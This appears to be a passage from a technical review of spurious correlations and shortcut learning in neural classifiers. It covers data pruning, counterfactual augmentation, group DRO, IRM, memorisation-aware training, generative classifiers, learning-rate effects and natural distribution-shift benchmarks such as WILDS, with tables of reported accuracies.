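Balancing treats all majority examples alike, but Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a few of them cause most of the network's reliance on the spurious correlation. They first trained a small ResNet on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and, early in training, measured each image's difficulty as the distance $\lVert p - y \rVert_2$ between the network's predicted probabilities $p$ and the correct label $y$, written as a list with a single 1. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 images from one class, 2% of that class, and trained a new network. They tested it by drawing the same line on images from a second class and counting how many it assigned to the first.

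When the line was on the 100 easiest images, the network misclassified almost none of the test images, even when the line covered a larger area. It learned the line in the first few passes but later stopped relying on it. When the line was on the 100 hardest images, the network misclassified nearly all of them.

Gradient starvation may explain this. The network soon fits easy images by their core feature, but its error on hard images lasts longer, and it can easily reduce that error by using the line.

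Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities. The task was to classify gender, and in the training set 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses substantially raised accuracy on women with glasses, but removing the easiest 97% did not help.

In that dataset, men with glasses were spread evenly over the range of difficulty. Someone who did not know about the glasses could therefore remove the hardest images in each class and still remove the harmful ones. This would backfire on Waterbirds, where the hardest images are mostly the counterexamples. Mulchandani and Kim instead used group labels there to remove hard images only from the majority groups, and also equalised the classes. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training. Keeping random majority images gave 92.7%, so the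 balance may matter more than the choice of images on Waterbirds.

Many existing pruning methods aim only to shrink a dataset without lowering average accuracy. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that such methods can produce highly biased classifiers. In an extreme case, Fazla and Hashemi kept the easiest tenth of the training images, ranked by the same kind of difficulty score. Worst-group accuracy was 39.9% on Waterbirds and zero on a set of digits whose colours almost always matched their labels.

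*Better than Balancing* takes a more direct approach, removing the training examples that most increase a network's reliance on the shortcut. It finds them using data attribution, which estimates how individual training examples affect the network's behaviour.

### Selecting data without group labels

Most of these methods require people to know the shortcut and label it in every example, which is impractical for web-scale pretraining data. Some researchers argue that the groups can instead be inferred from the training run. Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a network briefly, assumes that the examples the network gets wrong are the minority, and trains again with those examples repeated. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 76.2% for reweighting by class alone.

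This kind of inference depends on a shortcut strong enough to separate the groups early in training. Mulchandani and Kim found that the inference failed in their gender task, even when half the men in the training set wore glasses.

Fazla and Hashemi try to separate the difficulty of the shortcut from that of the core feature. Their selection procedure has five steps:

1. Train a biased network for a tenth of the usual number of passes. After each pass, weight every image by $\exp(-\text{loss}/\text{median loss})$, so that the images it already fits count more.
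2. Freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's scores. Images that the biased network already classifies correctly have little error left, so the second network learns mainly from the others.
3. Average each image's loss over training, separately for the two networks. The first average measures how hard the shortcut is in that image, and the second how hard the core feature is.
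4. Sort the images into two clusters by their losses in the biased network. Keep the high-loss cluster, which should contain the counterexamples, or a random part of it if it exceeds the quota.
5. Fill the remaining places from the low-loss cluster. If the final set is to contain at least 40% of the data, take the images with the easiest core features. If it is smaller, divide the images into 50 equal bins by core difficulty and draw evenly from the bins, because taking only easy images would leave too little variety.

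The average loss in step 3 is a proxy for self-influence that takes less compute, so the method uses signs of memorisation to choose the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on all the data and for networks trained on a selected tenth of it. Random selection with group labels is the baseline from the Waterbirds table above.

| Dataset | All data | Memorisation-guided tenth | Random tenth with group labels |
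|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 73.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars (city and country cars) | 66.0% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, memorisation-guided selection did about as well as random selection with known groups. The comparison is less fair on MetaShift, where a tenth of the dataset is smaller than the minority groups, so the random baseline chose only minority images and reversed the correlation. With a fifth of the data, the random baseline reached 80.8% and memorisation-guided selection reached 76.9%.

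Keeping more data weakened the effect, as it did with the other methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% with a tenth of the data to 83.7% with four fifths.

Fazla and Hashemi selected images without group labels. They did not tune the training settings but took them from earlier studies, which often had group labels for validation. This matters because Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Fazla and Hashemi also switched off the 50-bin rule for the coloured digits, so their procedure still needed some judgement about the dataset. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) avoids group labels even in validation, but it selects connections within a trained network instead of training examples.

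Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts in both the training and validation data. They inferred the groups with an automatic method that clusters heatmaps of the regions a network relies on, but it worked poorly when features were complex or the minority was very small. The validation sets also had too few minority images for choosing settings reliably. The most consistent method in their tests adds edited copies of training images, though Bender helped develop it.

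### Editing examples

Editing images can break a correlation without discarding data. Suppose someone copied every Waterbirds training image and replaced the bird in the copy with one from the other class. The set would grow from 4,795 to 9,590 images, and the background would match the label in exactly half of them.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and negative reviews into positive ones, while keeping each review coherent and changing no more than necessary. A horror film remains a horror film in both versions, so the genre no longer predicts the label. The researchers trained a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, on 1,707 original reviews, on their edited versions, or on both.

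| Trained on | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The poor accuracy after training on edited reviews alone suggests that editing also introduced new correlations. The editors favoured certain techniques, such as inserting adjectives, hinting at sarcasm or changing a rating from three stars to eight, and a network can learn these. The test reviews came from the same editing process, so the 92.0% accuracy is weak evidence of robustness to other shifts. The combined set was also twice as large as either part, which could account for some of the small gain on original reviews.

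Kaushik and colleagues got clearer evidence from a task like the one in MultiNLI, where a model judges how a second sentence relates to a first. A network that saw only the second sentence was right 69% of the time on the original data, because people had written the sentences for each label in recognisable ways. The editors made some revisions that changed only the first sentence and others that changed only the second. When trained on the original and edited pairs together, the network that saw only the second sentence did little better than guessing.

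Minimal edits may also teach a network to ignore useful words. If a review expresses praise in ten places and an editor changes only four, the other six appear under both labels. Two people who edited the same review often changed different words, with an average overlap of about 26%, so a single edit probably misses many of the words that could express the sentiment.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, criticised minimal edits for producing simplistic changes. They used a language model to write versions that stayed close to the original but varied more in wording. Adding these to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than adding human edits. Automatic editing also avoids much of the cost of human editing, for which Kaushik and colleagues paid \$0.65 per revision and about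 \$10,800 in total for a few thousand examples.

### Collecting data from several environments

A dataset can also gain counterexamples from new places. Suppose two nature reserves each supply equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the images from each. An image with a water background then has a 95% probability of showing a waterbird in either reserve, so the background has a stable relation to the label by the definition given at the start. Comparing the reserves therefore gives no reason to reject the background as a predictor, even if their lakes and forests look completely different. The second reserve adds counterexamples, which makes them harder to memorise, but more images from the first would do the same.

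If the background matches the label in 95% of images from the first reserve and 70% from the second, its relation to the label varies between reserves, while the relation between species and label stays the same. Ordinary training on the pooled images can't use this difference because it doesn't take into account which reserve each image came from. In the pooled data, the background matches 82.5% of the time, so it is still a useful shortcut. To benefit from the variation, researchers have to balance the data or use an objective that compares environments. Pooling alone removes the correlation only in special cases, for instance if the match in the second reserve were 5%.

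New environments can also bring new shortcuts. If one reserve supplies mostly waterbirds and the other mostly landbirds, anything that identifies the reserve, such as the camera or the light, helps predict the label. Delzer and Bender cite a network for detecting pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific markers because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. Collecting the classes in the same proportions at every site would stop the site from predicting the label, but it would not remove cues that vary with the label within each site.

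## How the objective and the optimiser change the outcome

Ordinary training pools the data from the two nature reserves, but an objective that keeps them separate can use the fact that the background predicts the bird better in one reserve than in the other. Changing what a network has to predict, or how large a step each update takes, has also led networks trained on the same data to rely on different features.

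### Average loss, worst loss and invariance

Divide the training data into groups $g$, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds, or into environments $e$, such as the two reserves. Let $R_g$ or $R_e$ be the average loss within one of them, and $p_g$ the share of examples in group $g$. With $\theta$ for all the network's weights, $f$ for its representation and $w$ for its last layer, three objectives are:

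$$\text{ERM:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \sum_g p_g R_g(\theta)$$

$$\text{Group DRO:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

$$\text{IRM:}\quad \min_{f,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w \circ f) \quad \text{subject to } w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ f) \text{ for every } e$$

ERM weights each group by its size, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the objective. The background rule does well on this objective because it misclassifies only 5% of the images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, minimises the highest group loss instead. The background rule does badly on that objective because it misclassifies every image in two groups.

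As Delzer and Bender describe it, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm uses all the groups in every update, not just the current worst one, and gives more weight to groups with larger past losses. The algorithm can also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, because small groups usually generalise worse. This term raises the group's weight but doesn't change the group's own gradient. On Waterbirds, the term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

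*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires a representation for which the same last layer is the best possible in every environment. If the background matches the bird in 95% of images from one reserve and 70% from another, the best log-odds for "waterbird" given a water background are $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ in the first and $\log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85$ in the second. No single weight on the background is best in both reserves, so a representation that holds only the background violates the constraint, while a representation of the bird's shape satisfies it.

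The constraint is hard to enforce directly, because each environment has its own minimisation inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the last layer at $w = 1$ and penalise any gradient that would change it:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d R_e(w \cdot f)}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^{2}\, \right]$$

The best background rule on the pooled reserves gives scores of $\pm 1.55$. The gradient for $w$ is then $-0.19$ in the first reserve and $+0.19$ in the second. These gradients cancel under ERM, which adds them directly. IRM squares each gradient before adding, so its penalty is positive.

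Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on digits in two colours. They made 25% of the labels wrong, so a network using only the digit's shape could score at most 75%. Colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% at test. Standard empirical risk minimisation (ERM) scored 17.1% at test, and IRM scored 66.9%.

### Where these objectives fall short

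A network that fits every training example has a loss near zero in every group and environment, so it does well on all three objectives even if it has memorised the exceptions and classifies new images by background. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO did no better than ERM on the worst group when both networks were trained to convergence with little regularisation. Group DRO had a large effect only with a strong weight penalty or early stopping.

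Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) also showed, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, that IRM can keep shortcuts in linear models unless there are more training environments than independent directions in which the spurious features vary. Suppose the background is three times as informative as the light in one reserve and a third as informative in the other. Neither cue is stable, but their sum may predict the label equally well in both reserves, in which case IRM accepts it. In a third reserve where both cues' relations to the label are reversed, the sum points to the wrong label.

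More environments solve the problem in the linear case, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found no such remedy for nonlinear models. They constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's objective in training but still behaves like an ERM predictor when the test data differ enough from the training data, which is the situation IRM was meant to handle.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many methods, including IRM and group DRO, using the same networks, search over training settings and seven datasets for each. No method beat carefully tuned ERM by more than about a point on average. Most of the datasets involved a change of style or place rather than a strong planted shortcut, so the result doesn't show that the methods are useless against shortcuts. On coloured digits, though, IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers chose its settings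 using data from the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues' result therefore depended partly on knowing what the shift would be.

### Training against held-out predictions

Memorisation hides a network's mistakes from any objective that uses only training loss. Memorisation-aware training (MAT), the method that Bayat and colleagues propose, brings those mistakes back by using predictions for examples that the predicting network did not train on:

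1. Split the training set at random into two halves and train a network on each, in a way that encourages both to learn the shortcut. This step comes from an earlier method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM).
2. For every example, take the scores of the network that did not train on it. Convert them into held-out probabilities $p(y^{\text{ho}} \mid x)$, using a temperature $\tau$ that sets how sharp they are.
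3. Calibrate these probabilities. Work out how often each true label $y$ goes with each held-out prediction $y^{\text{ho}}$ over the whole training set, and compute
$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \sum_{y^{\text{ho}}} p(y \mid y^{\text{ho}})\, p(y^{\text{ho}} \mid x)$$
4. Train a new network $f$ after shifting its scores, or logits, by the logarithm of the calibrated probabilities:
$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(\text{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \log \bar{p}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big),\ y_i\Big)$$
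5. Stop when worst-group accuracy on a validation set no longer improves. Without group labels, treat the validation images that the held-out predictions get wrong as the minority.

Suppose two classes are equally common, the background matches the label in 95% of examples, and the held-out predictions follow the background. Once calibrated, those predictions give the true label a probability of 0.95 for majority examples and 0.05 for minority examples. With the shift, the new network's error therefore starts at 0.05 on each majority example and 0.95 on each minority example. Each minority example contributes 19 times as much to the gradient on the background weight, but minority examples are 19 times as rare, so the two groups' contributions cancel. Under ERM, the error starts at 0.5 on every example, so the majority's total contribution is 19 times the minority's.

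Calibration matters because the two networks, each trained on half the data, may be far too confident. If they gave their answers a probability of 99.9% but were right only 95% of the time, the uncalibrated shift would make the minority examples dominate, and the new network would learn the reverse of the background rule.

Just Train Twice, described earlier, is a simpler related method that repeats the examples a briefly trained network gets wrong. It relies on stopping that network before it memorises them, whereas MAT gets its predictions for each example from a network that was not trained on that example.

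The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Bayat and colleagues report. They took most of the figures for rival methods from the original papers, so the training conditions were not identical.

| Method | Group labels available in | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
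| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| ERM | Neither | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| XRM with group DRO | Neither | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MAT | Neither | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

With group labels for validation, MAT slightly outperformed group DRO on all four datasets, even though group DRO also had group labels for every training example. Two other methods did better than MAT on Waterbirds, reaching about 90.5%. Without any group labels, MAT did almost as well on the two image datasets, but on CivilComments it fell from 74.0% to 68.1%, less than a point above ERM. XRM with group DRO, which infers the groups from the same kind of held-out mistakes that MAT uses, reached 72.2% on CivilComments.

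MAT also changed what the network memorised. On Waterbirds, self-influence scores were lower than under ERM and similar for majority and minority images. In the linear model of Theorem 2.2, MAT learned the core feature despite the noise that lets ERM memorise the exceptions.

### Learning to represent the whole input

ERM, group DRO, IRM and MAT all train a network to predict labels. When one feature is enough to predict them, training puts little pressure on the network to learn another. *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) tests objectives that don't use labels. Self-supervised training makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both versions similar representations. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs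 the image from them.

The researchers trained hidden layers with three self-supervised methods, four autoencoders and ordinary supervised learning, all on the same biased data. They then froze these layers and fitted two last layers, one on the training distribution and one on a small amount of shifted data. This splits the drop in accuracy under shift into two parts. With $c_i$ for the last layer from the training distribution and $c_o$ for the one from shifted data,

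$$\underbrace{\text{acc}_i(f, c_i) - \text{acc}_o(f, c_i)}_{\text{total drop}} = \underbrace{\text{acc}_o(f, c_o) - \text{acc}_o(f, c_i)}_{\text{bias of the last layer}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}_i(f, c_i) - \text{acc}_o(f, c_o)}_{\text{shift sensitivity}}$$

where $\text{acc}_i$ is accuracy on the training distribution and $\text{acc}_o$ accuracy on shifted data.

One dataset paired a handwritten 0 with a car and a 1 with a plane, much like the Dominoes images. Another gave each shape its own colour. The other two were real-world datasets, Camelyon17 and FMoW. The task in Camelyon17 is to find cancer in tissue images from different hospitals, and the task in FMoW is to identify buildings and other land use from satellite images. Shi and colleagues also made versions of these two in which an image's source fully predicted its label. The table gives accuracy on shifted data after refitting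 the last layer, averaged over the methods of each type.

| Training data | Self-supervised | Autoencoder | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and vehicle always match | 86.1% | 79.9% | 51.5% |
| Colour and shape always match | 82.7% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Camelyon17, original | 89.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Camelyon17, hospital predicts label | 80.9% | 83.1% | 73.4% |
| FMoW, original (worst group) | 29.6% | 22.8% | 35.6% |
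| FMoW, source predicts label (worst group) | 26.9% | 18.3% | 25.7% |

When the shortcut was perfect, the self-supervised networks retained the core feature better than the supervised ones, though only barely on FMoW. On the original FMoW data, supervised learning did better by six points. It also had by far the largest shift sensitivity there, at 37.7 points compared with 9.1 for self-supervised learning, but the supervised networks started from a much higher accuracy (about 73%, compared with 39%) and were still ahead after the drop.

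Self-supervised training did not make the whole classifier robust. On the digit and vehicle images, the bias of the last layer was 34.8 points, so the self-supervised networks scored about 51% when their last layer was fitted to the biased data. That is no better than guessing and about the same as the supervised network. The supervised network lacked the core feature, while the self-supervised networks had it but their last layer weighted it wrongly. Correcting the weighting still requires unbiased data. Shi and colleagues say that an earlier study of self-supervised learning and extreme shortcuts reached the opposite conclusion because it did not separate the representation from the last layer.

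Accuracy also varied widely between self-supervised methods. BYOL had the best accuracy on the coloured shapes (91.1%), but on the most biased version of Camelyon17 it scored 74.8%, while SimCLR scored 85.8%. Self-supervised training trains a network to ignore whatever the researchers' changes to the images alter, so what it learns presumably depends on which changes they choose.

### Classifying by generating

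A generative classifier models the input and still produces a label without a separate readout. For each class, it estimates how probable the input would be if it belonged to that class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\ p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built classifiers from generative models. For images they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a photograph, they added random noise to it, had the model predict the noise once for each class, and picked the class with the smallest average error. For text, they trained a language model with a class marker at the start of every passage. To classify a passage, they tried each marker and chose the one that made the passage most probable.

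They trained every network from random weights and chose settings by class-balanced validation accuracy, without group labels. In the table, shifted accuracy is the accuracy on the worst group, except on Camelyon17, where it is the average accuracy on a new hospital. The best rival is the highest-scoring of ERM, Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure (which trains a biased and a corrected network together) and class-balanced training.

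| Dataset | ERM, unshifted | Generative, unshifted | ERM, shifted | Best rival, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

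The generative classifiers had the best shifted accuracy on all five datasets, but the gain was 46 points on Waterbirds and only half a point on CelebA. The Waterbirds result should be read alongside that of pretrained networks with a refitted last layer, which exceed 90% on the same dataset. On CivilComments, the generative classifier improved shifted accuracy but lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy.

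Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the training signal. In a network that predicts labels, gradient starvation sets in once the shortcut fits the majority. A generative model can always make an example somewhat more probable by modelling it better, so it keeps learning from the majority. They measured gradients during training on CivilComments and found that the majority's gradient soon vanished in the label-predicting network, and the minority's later decayed. In the generative model, the two stayed close together and rose slightly.

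They also tested two other explanations. The first was size, since diffusion models are much larger than the image classifiers they were compared with. But enlarging those classifiers did not help, and on text the generative model was the smaller of the two. The second was that modelling text teaches a network better features. To test this, the researchers moved the class label to the end of each passage, so that the same language model learned to predict the text without the label and then the label from the text. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% when it learned only to predict the label and 61.4% for the generative classifier.

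This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found that modelling the input does help. The results may differ because Shi and colleagues fitted a new last layer to shifted data before measuring accuracy, whereas the network in the experiment with the marker at the end learned to predict the label from biased data. That network may have represented the core feature but given it too little weight.

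A linear example shows how a generative classifier sets those weights. Li and colleagues used data with a core feature that varies around the label $y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shortcut that equals $yB$ in 90% of examples and $-yB$ in the rest, and many noise inputs. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative method, fits a bell curve to each class. When the features are independent within each class, it gives each one a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. Multiplying each weight by the feature's typical size gives its contribution to the score:

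$$\text{core: } \frac{2}{\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \text{shortcut: } \frac{2 \times 0.8B}{0.36B^2} \times B = 4.4$$

The size $B$ of the shortcut cancels out. In the linear theory of ordinary training, by contrast, a larger shortcut needs a smaller weight, so the model relies on it more. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the core feature contributes 89, or 20 times as much as the shortcut. With $\sigma = 0.6$, it contributes only 5.6, barely more than the shortcut. Simulations by Li and colleagues fit this pattern. At $\sigma = 0.15$, with 1,024 noise inputs, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. At $\sigma = 0.6$, logistic regression did better than discriminant analysis on both ordinary and shifted data.

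Generative classifiers therefore rely most on the feature that agrees with the label most consistently, which helps only if that is the core feature. When the noise was weak, logistic regression again performed better on both kinds of data. A diffusion classifier also has to run the network many times for every class, which Li and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical at present.

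### Large learning rates

The optimiser can also influence which feature the network relies on, even when the objective stays the same. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks at different constant learning rates until they fitted the whole training set, then tested them on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They used artificial data, digits and small photographs with planted shortcuts, CelebA and Waterbirds, and architectures from simple fully connected networks to a vision transformer. Higher learning rates generally gave higher accuracy under shift, up to the point where training became unstable.

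The networks trained at high learning rates also kept more of their accuracy after Barsbey and colleagues removed whole neurons. The researchers compared the learning rate with batch size, momentum, two weight penalties and two methods designed to improve generalisation. A high learning rate matched or beat each at combining robustness, compressibility and use of the core feature, and adding a weight penalty could improve the combination further.

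One proposed explanation for why a high learning rate reduces reliance on a shortcut starts early in training, when the network has learned the shortcut and misclassifies the minority examples, where the shortcut fails. A high learning rate makes the network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong about these examples. When all the scores are multiplied by $k$, the loss on a wrong answer grows roughly in proportion to $k$, while the loss on a correct answer shrinks exponentially. Suppose 5% of the examples are in the minority and the margins are $+1$ for the majority and $-1$ for the minority. The minority then accounts for 18% of the total loss, rising to about 98% when the scores are five times as large. On this account, the network relies less on the shortcut because its large updates come mostly from minority examples.

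The same imbalance causes gradient starvation. Whether it helps depends on what the network learns from the minority examples. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that at a low learning rate the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the minority examples, while at a high rate the large updates disrupt the parts of the network that carry the shortcut. The XOR theorem described earlier assumes a small learning rate, so it doesn't conflict with this account.

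The experimental evidence for the mechanism is mostly correlational. Across learning rates, accuracy under shift correlated closely and positively with the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training. Barsbey and colleagues prove how the losses scale once a network already follows the shortcut, and that this scaling can increase the gradients reaching the parts of the network that use the shortcut. But they say their work is far from a full explanation.

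They also argue that hidden shortcuts may explain part of the known benefit of high learning rates on ordinary image datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained at higher rates classified more test images correctly and relied less on the background, judging by heatmaps of the pixels that affected their answers. On ImageNet the gain in accuracy was at most about two points.

### Corrections under common conditions

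Delzer and Bender applied five corrections to the same biased networks, under much harsher conditions than the usual benchmarks. Most papers on a new method compare it with rivals on datasets and settings their authors chose. Eight of the nine training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each minority group, and the matching validation sets had two in each minority group. These eight were two versions each of artificial squares, faces with watermarks, Camelyon17 and hair colour in CelebA. The ninth contained microscope images of ovarian follicles, where follicle size happens to correlate with growth stage.

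Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it from the activations. RR-ClArC changes the objective instead. It adds a penalty for how strongly the network's output $F$ responds when the activations $a$ move along the shortcut direction $v$:

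$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, \big(\nabla_a F(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits an image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the image's true class has also changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

The table averages their results. The last two columns cover the five training sets for which an automatic method could infer usable group labels. (CFKD does not use group labels.)

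| Correction | Worst group, nine sets | Average over groups, nine sets | Average over groups, five sets: true labels | Five sets: inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 35.8% | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 47.9% | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
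| CFKD | 63.4% | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Every correction helped on average, but none helped reliably. On one version of Camelyon17, RR-ClArC and CFKD did not improve average group accuracy, and CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Last-layer retraining, which was very effective on Waterbirds, had only 32 images to learn from on most of the training sets, and the network had already fitted all of them.

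The ranking partly reflects how Delzer and Bender set up the comparison. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, as a stand-in for a human expert, so CFKD used information that the other methods lacked. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to repair one that was already biased. The comparison also leaves out IRM, Just Train Twice and MAT.

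Replacing the true group labels with inferred ones lowered the average for all four methods that need group labels, though only slightly for group DRO. On some training sets, the inferred labels gave better results than the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the tiny validation sets. With two validation images in a minority group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice of settings is nearly random.

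Larger datasets have the same problem when nobody has labelled the groups. With group labels for validation, Just Train Twice scored 86.7% on the worst Waterbirds group in Bayat and colleagues' table, 14 points above ERM. When Li and colleagues chose its settings without group labels, it scored 32.9%, less than a point above ERM. On CelebA it scored 42.1%, below ERM's 50.5%. Li and colleagues started from random weights rather than pretrained ones, which explains some of the difference in absolute scores but doesn't obviously explain why the advantage over ERM disappeared.

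## Natural shifts, pretrained models and medical systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had planted a shortcut in the training data or already knew of one. Outside such experiments, many properties of the data change at once, and nobody has a full list of them. This happens, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner or an ecologist moves a camera to another valley. Researchers study these natural shifts by testing models on unaltered data from another place, time or source.

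### Test data from other places and times

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets of this kind, including versions of Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments. Each example is labelled with its domain, such as the hospital, camera or reviewer it came from. In some datasets, the network is tested on domains missing from the training set, such as new hospitals or cameras. In others, the same domains appear in the training and test sets, and the score is the accuracy on the domain where the network does worst. FMoW combines the two, because its test images are newer than its training images and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the network does worst.

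It is hard to measure how much a distribution shift reduces accuracy. Suppose a network trained to find ears of wheat in photographs of European fields does worse on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in North America, the task would be harder there for any network. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the network with a second one trained partly on North American fields, testing both on the same images. When they had too little data for this, they compared the network's score on the new domains with its score on unseen examples from the training domains, which doesn't rule out that the new domains are harder.

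The table shows seven of the ten datasets. The two middle columns of figures are for ordinary training (ERM). The last column gives the best result among IRM, group DRO and CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the representation.

| Dataset and task | What changes | ERM without the shift | ERM with the shift | Best of three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
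| iWildCam, animal species | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Camelyon17, tumours | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, genetic treatment of cells | New laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| FMoW, land use | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Amazon, star ratings | New users, tenth percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
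| Py150, code completion | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

(The scores are accuracies in per cent, except on iWildCam, where an F1 score gives rare species the same weight as common ones.)

The three methods helped substantially only on CivilComments, where the failing groups are known minorities in the training data. Even there, the gains from CORAL and IRM came from showing the network more minority examples. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops, so the benchmark shows that natural shifts can be damaging but not how often they are. They list five other real-world shifts that caused little harm, such as a change of location in driving scenes.

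ImageNet has its own family of shifted test sets:

- **ImageNetV2** repeats the original collection process with new photographs.
- **ObjectNet** shows everyday objects against varied backgrounds, rotated and seen from unusual viewpoints.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** contains black-and-white sketches, and **ImageNet-R** contains paintings and other renditions of 200 classes.
- **ImageNet-A** contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

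ImageNetV2 has the mildest shift of these, yet *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best networks on the old test set were still the best on the new one. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting after years of competition on the old test set.

### Accuracy on a line

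That stable ranking turned out to be part of a much more regular pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. After they had rescaled both axes with the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$, the points for many shifts fell close to a straight line:

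$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + b$$

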